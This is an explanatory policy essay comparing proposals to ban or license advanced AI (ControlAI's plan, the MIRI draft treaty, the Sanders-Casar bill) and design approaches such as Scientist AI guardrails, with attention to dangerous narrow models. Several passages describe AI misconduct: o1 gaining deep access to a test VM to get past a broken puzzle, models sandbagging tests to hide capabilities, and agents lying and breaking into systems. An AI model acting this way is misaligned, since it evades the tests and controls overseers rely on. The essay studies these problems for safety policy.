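The ban on environmental breakout covers AI that escapes the computers or networks its operators have confined it to. Miotti's example is a security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model faced a broken puzzle. The model gained deep access to the virtual machine running the test, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there, without ever leaving the server. Miotti wants outside inspectors, rather than the company, to decide whether such a case counts as a breakout.

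ControlAI has worded this rule in two ways. In its brief for national governments, AI must not be *able* to escape or to access external systems. In its brief for Britain and the American submission, AI must not do so. The first wording would outlaw a capable program as soon as it was finished, rather than only after it had broken in somewhere. Every version lets the regulator forbid access that the system's operator has authorised, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe. The American submission adds that the rule should keep AI models from posing cybersecurity threats, so it bears on hacking tools as well as runaway systems.

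A narrow model that only answers questions does not break these rules, because it does not build AI or leave the environment where its operator runs it. Only the ban on unbounded AI could stop its developer.

### What makes an AI bounded

The idea of a bound comes from engineering. Bridge designers can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before anyone builds it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do long after testing it. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti argued that a developer should be able to state, before deployment, what a system will and won't do.

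Miotti gave two examples of systems that already come close to this standard. One is a neural network that looks for cancer in medical images. It was trained only on pictures of cancer and can only output text, so its developer can be fairly confident that it won't hack other systems, run code or improve itself. The other is AlphaFold, which returns only protein structures. Miotti granted that certainty is hard to reach, but thought AlphaFold's developers could estimate with high confidence that it will stay within protein folding, especially if nobody connects it to other tools.

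The two systems are bounded for different reasons. The cancer program is safe because it has learned only about tumours. Limiting it to text hardly restricts it, since text can contain a recipe for nerve gas as easily as a diagnosis. AlphaFold, by contrast, is restricted by its output format and its lack of tools, because a list of atomic coordinates can't send an email or switch off a power station.

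But restricting a program to one type of output does not limit the harm that output can do. A program that outputs only four-digit numbers is harmless if the numbers are random, but a thief could use it if they are the PINs of other people's bank cards. The harm depends on what the numbers reveal and who reads them. The same is true of chemical formulas, computer code and genetic sequences. For the cancer program, Miotti rules out only harms that the software would cause by itself.

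Elsewhere in the interview, Miotti recognises that a more powerful AlphaFold covering most of chemistry and biology would not itself be an adversary, but could enable new pathogens that kill millions if it fell into the wrong hands. Miotti expects misuse to remain a problem even if researchers learn to control AI. In response, the plan proposes an international research body, guarded as closely as military secrets, which could share its most dangerous results only with participating governments. That body might be a good place for such a system. However, the plan creates the body only in a later phase, and a private laboratory could first build a model that needs as little computation as AlphaFold.

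Miotti also thinks developers could bound a general system. For instance, a developer might guarantee that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model hadn't inferred any from other material. The developer of a model trained only on chemistry can also predict with great confidence that its output will be about chemistry, but the model's ability in chemistry is the reason to worry about it.

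### Capabilities of concern

The rule on unbounded AI is better than the examples because it requires a safety case for a system's capabilities of concern, whatever form the output takes. A narrow model with a dangerous ability could therefore count as "unbounded" even though its function is well understood.

The brief doesn't list the forbidden capabilities. ControlAI would have the AI Safety Board define the thresholds and capabilities that matter for licensing, and presumably the forbidden capabilities too. The closest the brief comes to a list is in the regulator's mandate, where the examples of dangerous capabilities all concern escape: unauthorised replication, environmental breakout and autonomous self-improvement. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti described a much wider category: any capability that people consider dangerous or that is illegal in a given jurisdiction.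 The examples were helping to develop biological weapons and assisting with classified information about nuclear weapons.

For narrow systems, the choice between these readings matters more than any of the plan's thresholds. If only escape counts, the developer of a model that answers questions could write the safety case quickly. If Miotti's examples count, it would be illegal to build an expert virology model of any size without a safety case, which is stricter than Aguirre's tiers. Tying the category to local law would also mean that a capability could be forbidden in one country and allowed in another.

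The safety case described in the brief for national governments leaves out the AI's users, but the ControlAI brief for Britain and the American submission ask for a robust safety case "regarding" the capabilities of concern. That wording could also cover who can log in, how easily someone could steal the model, and what its operator does about suspicious requests. The developer of an expert virology model would have to base its case on safeguards like these, because nobody could claim that the model lacked the knowledge.

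It isn't clear that anyone would check the safety case for a model below the compute thresholds. Its developer would have no training licence to apply for, and ControlAI's papers set out no separate procedure for submitting a safety case. Miotti would put the burden of proof on companies, at least for breakout, but a regulator would still have to learn that a small model existed before asking for its safety case.

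The ban would then work by deterrence, like much of criminal law. That has some value, because a careful university would probably consult its lawyers before training a model that a regulator might delete.

### Categorical and graduated rules

Aguirre contrasts the categorical prohibitions in ControlAI's plan with his own graduated restrictions. The contrast is accurate for superintelligence, which ControlAI's regulator would forbid regardless of a developer's precautions. It fits the rule on unbounded AI less well, because a developer can avoid that prohibition by producing a safety case, much as the developer of a system in Aguirre's middle tier gets permission to deploy it.

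The two plans differ more in what triggers the requirement for a safety case. Aguirre's plan looks at how many of certain properties a system has, so an expert self-driving car needs a safety case and a virology model that only answers questions may not. ControlAI's plan looks at whether the system can do something dangerous, so on Miotti's wider reading the virology model does need one.

For dangerous narrow systems, Aguirre's plan has a better procedure than ControlAI's because regulators check the developer's argument, but it applies those checks to the wrong systems. ControlAI's rule targets the right systems but depends on their developers to come forward.

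A categorical rule also puts pressure on whoever defines its terms to define them narrowly. If every system the rule covers is illegal until someone justifies it, a board will hesitate to include ordinary vaccine research. A graduated scheme could require the vaccine researchers only to register.

### Attempts to break the plan

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, held one to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* reproduces the summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, which covers six of the plan's policies. The entry calls the plan's definitions vague, its policies on AI capabilities technically unsound, and its licensing system inequitable. It also argues that states have too little incentive to join the treaty and that the plan makes no provision for rare, extreme events. Its proposed remedies include oversight that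 begins where chips are made, and a moratorium on general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it. The entry concedes that even these changes wouldn't guarantee twenty years without superintelligence. A reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out its point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

For narrow systems, the most important complaint is the one about definitions. Monitoring chip factories would do little to control narrow models that need few chips, and a moratorium on general AI would not cover them.

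Developers could also get around the compute thresholds more directly, by training several models just under the limit and merging them, buying chips on the grey market, or training a modest model and using more compute when it answers. Miotti addressed some of these methods on the Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2024, saying that spreading a training run across many distant data centres is inefficient because the chips have to exchange information quickly. He also said that using more compute for answers makes a compute limit less reliable but not useless, and that the remote-worker test and the prohibitions can catch some of the models that fall below it. These replies are decent for general models, but they don't help with a model like AlphaFold, whose training run was so far below the threshold that its developer has no need to evade it.

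Enforcement is harder still, because the plan depends on regulators who can stand up to powerful companies and officials. Such regulators may be especially hard to establish in China, where local governments have protected valued industries before. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

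Miotti models international oversight on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors already work in China's civil nuclear industry. That precedent is more encouraging, but it depends on having something physical to inspect, such as uranium. AI inspectors would look for large stocks of chips, whereas a forbidden narrow model might be a file on one researcher's laptop.

### From licences to a ban

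Over 2025 and 2026, ControlAI's campaign moved from licensing towards a simpler demand for a ban. Licensing was still central in March 2025, when ControlAI told the White House that the United States could safely build "tool" or "narrow" AI for purposes from cancer research to national security, because such AI would lack the capabilities that make a system dangerous to develop and disloyal to its users. This is true of most narrow systems, but it comes close to treating narrow AI as safe by definition. The submission compares superintelligence to nerve gas and lab-grown plagues, but doesn't discuss narrow systems that help someone make either.

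By December 2025, more than 100 British lawmakers had backed a call to regulate advanced AI. In California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, Miotti says that governments can prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors while leaving untouched "many benign specialised AI applications". "Benign" implies that some specialised applications are not benign, but the quoted remark doesn't specify how regulators should treat those.

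ControlAI then drafted the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and begin moving Britain towards leading talks on an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It has little chance of passing, because bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked for government support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

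*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government has not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. Such measures might suit dangerous narrow systems better than ControlAI's bill would, because a model that designs pathogens is plainly a security risk but isn't obviously a precursor to superintelligence.

Campaigners have made much the same demand in other countries. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records a call, backed by supporters from several parties, for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. Miotti's (2026) *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".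 Perrigo's (2026) *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* links the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

A ban on superintelligence is much easier to explain to a legislator than three licences and a theory of bounded systems. But the British bill's stated aims don't include anything like the old rule on unbounded AI, which was the part of ControlAI's plan most likely to stop a dangerous narrow system.

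## Bans on superintelligence that leave narrow AI free

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the Sanders and Casar bill both rely mainly on prohibition, but they define the forbidden systems differently. The treaty's definition is based mostly on the size of a training run, so it treats a small model trained on viruses like other small models. The bill adds a list of forbidden traits, two of which concern weapons and hacking, so it would probably outlaw some dangerous narrow systems that the treaty permits, along with some useful ones that its sponsors would presumably like to keep.

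### Training limits in the draft treaty

A developer could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's lower threshold, without telling anyone. For a run between that threshold and the ban at 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report the code, data and expected computation to an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the agency could pause it later if something alarmed its staff. MIRI's *Summary* also gives a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is additional training of an existing model.

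The ban would apply to training runs smaller than those behind some models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because setting it too high could be disastrous. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the threshold more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

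Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

A laboratory with 16 unmonitored H100 chips could train a model that needs as much computation as AlphaFold in seven hours, by Aguirre's estimate of what AlphaFold used. It could reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. Both times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed, which is roughly 10^15 operations per second each.

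Adapting a published model would be easier still. The 10^22 FLOP allowed without approval is a four-hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and the treaty lets people keep using existing AI, so someone could apparently turn an open-weight model into a hacking specialist without reporting it. Aguirre's rules would count the compute from the original training, but the treaty's separate limit for post-training suggests that the treaty would not. If it did, any adapted version of DeepSeek-R1 would already exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit above which training is banned.

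### What a compute ceiling measures

Engineers often estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments or other small units of data the model learns from). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

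Under the formula, training a model with a billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11 operations, or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, whether the tokens come from cookbooks or viral genomes. The treaty would let developers train either model without approval.

Compute is a reasonable trigger for restricting general AI. A model that can write code, discuss history and plan a business has to learn from very varied material, which takes many parameters and many tokens. A specialist model has less to learn and can excel with much less compute. A compute ceiling therefore restricts narrow systems less, including the dangerous ones. It can also be too strict, because a harmless weather model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would need special permission.

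Lowering the compute limit would not help much. To cover a virology model the size of AlphaFold, governments would have to set it at around 10^20 FLOP. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a home computer could perform that much computation within a few weeks. The drafters chose their thresholds partly to avoid restricting most household and personal use.

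Regulators could instead base the trigger partly on subject matter, for example by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. The treaty provides some of the powers this would require. The Coalition Technical Body can update the thresholds, and in an emergency its director can change the key ones for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. The agency can also test new models, but it does so to revise the training thresholds. If testers found a small biology model to be dangerous, lowering the general threshold would be a clumsy response.

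### Who decides what counts as narrow

The treaty's rules on research and training both allow narrow AI. Article VIII restricts research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes work on more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to develop. The article permits narrow applications, and MIRI gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples.

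Article IV allows the Coalition Technical Body to authorise certain specialised training runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". Presumably this includes some runs above the ban's compute limit, since smaller runs can already get approval. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can veto the agency's decisions. A separate division of the agency, with staff from each signatory, maintains the research restrictions. But developers don't have to apply to train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, so nobody decides whether such a model is safe or even narrow.

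MIRI's account of these permissions does not exclude dangerous fields. The virology model would fit under scientific discovery, and its developer could truthfully claim a medical purpose. The hacking system looks less like MIRI's examples, but Article VIII would restrict research on it only if the work advanced general AI or threatened verification. A program that broke into the equipment monitoring AI chips would threaten verification, but one that broke into hospitals would not.

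The agency would have more control over a large specialised run. Its staff could examine the training data, and an inspector who found a huge collection of viral genomes would probably ask what it was for. However, the treaty's main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, and a developer could fairly object that a model which only answers questions about viruses is unrelated to that risk.

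One of the precedents for Article VIII would also suit dangerous narrow systems. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which comes from the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret because of its subject, from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The treaty uses the doctrine as a model for controlling research that makes AI more capable, but governments could use the same approach for AI research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

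MIRI's suggested path to the treaty does mention cyberattacks. As a first step, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. This promise would be worth having, but it would cover only how the two governments use hacking systems. Both could still build them, and the promise would not bind criminal gangs.

### Why the drafters leave narrow AI alone

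Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. The exemptions give governments less to lose by signing, because hospitals could keep developing diagnostic software and factories could keep automating. Scher and colleagues also grant that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but defend this one because they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous. That defence doesn't extend to a virology model, for which a licence might be enough.

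The treaty also needs nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. To persuade reluctant governments to join, Scher and colleagues would offer them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which would appeal only if those uses were valuable.

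Finally, a limit on chips and computation is fairly easy to check. As a last resort, the treaty would let countries take targeted cyber or military action against facilities developing superintelligence. A treaty with that penalty should have few, clear prohibitions, because a dispute between two nuclear powers over whether a vaccine laboratory's software counts as a weapon would be dangerous.

This is the best reason for keeping dangerous narrow systems out of the treaty, but countries could still regulate them under national law. The treaty already requires each country to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions. A government could let the same agency license virology models, and punish violations with fines and prison sentences instead of air strikes.

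### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that preceded the bill's introduction, defined a system as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

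The introduced version may be slightly narrower. According to Cappelletti, it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that can plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The difference matters for AGI, because a system that merely matched human cognitive ability would meet only the earlier definition. It matters less for narrow systems such as the virology model, which would probably meet neither.

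The precursor traits are much more likely to catch a narrow system. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Reason explains, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six it lists. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these five:

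- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

A narrow system can do any of these things. The hacking system exists to break into computers, and the virology model could very probably help someone design a biological weapon, even if its developer built it for vaccine research. Read literally, the bill would ban both at any size. This is stricter than ControlAI's rule on unbounded AI, which lets a developer defend a system with a safety case. The bill may not ban the armed drone, because the weapons trait covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a drone that carries ordinary explosives does not clearly display any of the five traits.

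A defence lawyer could argue, however, that the ban does not cover the virology model. The model could help start a pandemic, but it is hard to see how answering questions about viruses "could lead to" superintelligence. Most narrow systems would escape the ban if a court required every banned system to meet that condition, but the ban would cover them if the court treated the six listed traits as precursors by definition. The second reading fits the ban on displaying even one trait, but the first better fits the bill's title and Casar's assurances. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about the possibility of medical breakthroughs.

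The literal reading would also cover a lot of harmless software. A program that plays poker well has to bluff, which is a way of deceiving humans. Protein-structure programs help vaccine designers and might slightly help weapon designers too, so their legality would depend on how much help counts as uplift. Legislators could avoid prison sentences over harmless software by requiring that a system pose a serious danger to the public as well as have a listed trait.

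The bill's criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so the founder of a virology company might be guilty without wanting anyone to build a weapon. The ban on possession could also apply to people who merely download a forbidden model.

The bill's pause and approval system are less suited to narrow AI. Like the treaty's thresholds, the pause is based on training compute, regardless of a model's subject matter. After the pause, companies would submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment. That process would be sensible for an expert virology model, but a small one would not go through it and would face only the precursor ban.

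### The charge that the bill would outlaw current AI

Reason argues that the bill would criminalise AI that companies already use. It cites the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits.

The charge looks correct. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason says it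 is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the bill also covers automating research, and "greatly" does not apply to that part.

Sanders and Casar could reply that a law against dangerous AI should apply to dangerous AI that already exists. That is fair, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of their bill, under which the new department is supposed to approve advanced systems once the pause ends. If nearly every advanced system displays a forbidden trait, the department will have very little to approve.

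Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of what they have done. For dangerous narrow systems, this is mostly a strength. Governments ban private stocks of nerve gas before anyone is killed, and a model that could help cause a pandemic deserves similar caution. The harder problem is that the model, unlike nerve gas, may also help prevent a pandemic.

The think tank ITIF (2026) called the proposed ban a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF was responding to the announcement, before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Narrow AI could still provide some of the medical benefits, which is part of the case for leaving it free. But the precursor list weakens this argument, since a biology model that can design new vaccines may also be capable enough to count as uplift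 for weapons.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The estimate that China could catch up in six months gives their objection some support. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

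The objection is weaker for dangerous narrow systems. If the United States stops American companies from releasing a model that helps people make pathogens, criminals have one fewer source of help, even if China does nothing. The benefit would shrink if a foreign developer released an equally good model, but the ban could still give people time to improve vaccines and screening.

Casar later suggested a narrower bill, telling the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Reason notes that the current bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so a separate bill could at least be clearer. But a bill limited to self-improvement would omit the traits concerning weapons and hacking, which are the current bill's best means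 of controlling dangerous narrow systems.

Several newer proposals rely more on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems. It addresses cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human control.

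Testing suits a virology model better than a compute ceiling or a blanket ban, because a regulator can find out what information the model can provide and then decide who may use it. But if legislators define "advanced" AI by the size of its training run, a small virology model will be exempt from testing.

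## Safety through design: tool AI, AI services and Scientist AI

The plans covered so far rely on governments to decide which systems people may build, while an older line of work relies more on how engineers design them. Its supporters want AI that has no goals of its own, so that even a very capable system would have no reason to escape or resist its owners. This is a promising way to keep control of AI, but it does much less to prevent misuse, because a malicious user can still give the system a harmful goal.

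### From tools to services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. One objection, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its users but isn't trying to maximise anything.

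Another post, *Tools versus agents*, quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool and agent AI. Both work out which action would best achieve a chosen aim. A tool then describes the action to its user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. In the post's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can read both plans before anything happens.

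This approach relies on the person reading the AI's plan to reject it if it is harmful. That works well when the AI has misunderstood its instructions, but not when the reader wants to carry out the harmful plan. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that traces the idea of tool AI to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn, acknowledges that people can misuse even a safe tool.

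Critics at the time also doubted that a powerful tool would stay a tool. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a strong enough search for solutions is more or less a goal, so tools could be dangerous in the same ways as agents. The post also gives the opposing intuition that tools are safer because people can see more of what the tools are doing.

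In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) looks at the whole AI industry instead of a single machine, and expects advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each performing certain tasks. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligence could do, without any single agent in charge. Agents would still exist, but only as one kind of product.

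Drexler uses translation as his example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. A translation service has a bounded task, but Drexler argues that its knowledge needn't be bounded, since knowing a lot about the world improves translations. This is sensible for translation, but it also means that a bounded task reveals little about what a system knows. A service that only answers questions could still hold knowledge that people should worry about.

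In a chapter on the services' "ample risks", Drexler warns that they could empower bad actors, make disruptive and addictive applications easier to build, and help someone create a dangerous general agent. Elsewhere Drexler points out that a problematic service need not be a problematic agent, which describes the virology model well. But the passage on bad actors is less than a page long, and the services model could make their work easier. If one service can develop others on request, a person who wants a hacking tool may no longer need to know how to build one.

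Drexler's safety measures include models that predict what people would approve or disapprove of. A service could use such a model to reject a request that almost everyone would condemn, if its operator chose to install it. Scientist AI includes a more developed version of this idea.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its tendency to prefer some outcomes over others, and intelligence is its ability to acquire and use knowledge. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one would prevent most disasters of this kind. Developers of narrow AI limit its intelligence. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence and generality, but it would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

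The system has two main components. A world model proposes theories, meaning statements about causes and effects that might explain the available data. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions. In principle it calculates

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

X is the question, Y is a possible answer, D is the data, and the sum runs over every theory T. The system averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that fit the data and are simple. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the result.

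Scientist AI averages the predictions of competing theories partly for safety. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, and one gives a new drug a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. An ordinary neural network might use only the second theory and output a risk of zero. Scientist AI should output 20%, the average of the two.

Keeping goals out of an AI depends on how it is trained. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio asks what causes incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio and colleagues blame such behaviour largely on two standard training methods. Developers train models to imitate human writing, which is full of human drives, and then reward them for answers or actions that get good results.

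Scientist AI would be trained on data that distinguishes the fact that someone made a claim from the truth of the claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement from the Flat Earth Society. The system would record that the society made the statement and separately estimate whether it is true. It is meant to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate it.

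Bengio and colleagues would also train the system on a fixed set of data, so that its predictions could not improve its score by changing the world. An AI rewarded for long-run accuracy might otherwise learn to make the world more predictable, for instance by steering people towards the outcomes it had forecast. The system would keep no memory between questions. If a forecast might affect the result, as with an election, a user could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

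Such a system could still help with experiments by suggesting the ones most likely to show which theory is right. People would carry them out, so a scientist would still decide what is done in the laboratory, much as the person reading a plan from one of Karnofsky's tools decides whether to follow it. This is a good safeguard if the scientist is trustworthy.

### The guardrail, step by step

Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's actions and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. For example, it could check the actions of an AI agent that looks after a hospital's computers under a rule that it must not endanger patients.

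1. The agent proposes to install a software update tonight.
2. Scientist AI generates plausible readings of the rule. One reading forbids only the failure of life-support machines, while another forbids any delay to urgent treatment.
3. It estimates the chance that the update would violate at least one reading. Say this is 0.1% for a life-support failure and 2% for a delay. A life-support failure would also delay treatment, so the combined figure is 2%.
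4. It compares the figure with a limit. If the limit is 1%, it blocks the update, and the hospital can ask a technician to decide.

The update would have gone ahead under the first reading alone. An agent trying to finish its task has a reason to prefer the most convenient reading of a rule, and this procedure stops it from benefiting. The guardrail would also reject questions that rest on contradictory or nearly impossible assumptions, because such assumptions mathematically allow almost any answer.

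The 2026 paper gives a formula for a similar check on the system's own answers. Instead of looking only at the chance of harm, it compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

H is a harmful event specified by the designers. The system itself estimates both probabilities, and the guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a limit chosen in advance. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the guardrail withholds an answer and 1% if it releases the answer. The odds rise roughly tenfold, from 1 in 999 to 1 in 99, and Δ is about 2.3. With α set at 0.69, the guardrail would withhold any answer that at least doubled the odds of harm, including this one.

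Because the formula compares odds, it allows a smaller increase in the chance of harm when harm is rare than when it is common. With the same limit, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.03%, but release one that raised it from 20% to 30%. This is reasonable for catastrophes, which are normally very unlikely, but would work badly where harm is already likely, such as on a battlefield.

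Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each multiplied the odds of harm by 1.5 would all pass the guardrail, but if their effects compounded, the odds would rise about 58-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest a risk budget for a whole deployment. Compounding matters for misuse because a person with a criminal project can divide it into questions that look innocent. The surrounding software could give the guardrail a user's earlier questions, but the user could spread them over several accounts.

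The formula also counts refusing to answer as safe, though refusing to answer a doctor during an epidemic could lead to deaths. The 2026 paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

### What the safety argument covers

A guardrail is only as good as its estimates, and a Scientist AI that underestimated harm would approve dangerous actions. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces such a system:

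P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The paper sorts all the systems that training could start from into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because training doesn't reward causing harm, and so doesn't directly favour dangerous systems. They also consider only harms that would require either many mistakes that fit together or very large mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a one-in-a-hundred chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be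 10^-20,000. The figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

The argument is strong against an AI that secretly works towards a takeover, but much weaker against a person who needs one more answer to finish a dangerous project. A single wrong approval could be enough, and in the chatbot example the chance of a single error was one in a hundred. The paper excludes harm from isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and questions that users design to fool the system.

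The theorem is also hard to apply because developers can't directly compute C or R in practice. They could train many systems and search for dangerous ones, which might show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. Where no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. Regulators therefore shouldn't expect a guardrail to stop every dangerous answer without also refusing some legitimate researchers. The result does not show that guardrails work badly in practice, and Scientist AI's guardrail relies on probabilities and isn't presented as perfect.

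*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI used as a guardrail could not reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. If the guardrail were as capable as the agent, it would be unclear why anyone needed the untrusted agent. One answer is that people may want the agent because it can act, for example by installing a software update, while a Scientist AI only reports probabilities. That answer is less convincing when the untrusted model only gives information, since an equally capable Scientist AI could do the same job.

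*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. This seems the right way to use it. The other parts would be especially important against misuse, which the safety theorem doesn't address.

### LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts its later funding from the Canadian and German governments at 300 million Canadian dollars.

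Its July 2026 paper is a theoretical argument, not a test of a finished system. For example, it sets out what the method for separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't supply a completed algorithm. The paper lists several assumptions that researchers still need to check by experiment, including that the system will correctly interpret factual questions in fields where most of its data is people's opinions.

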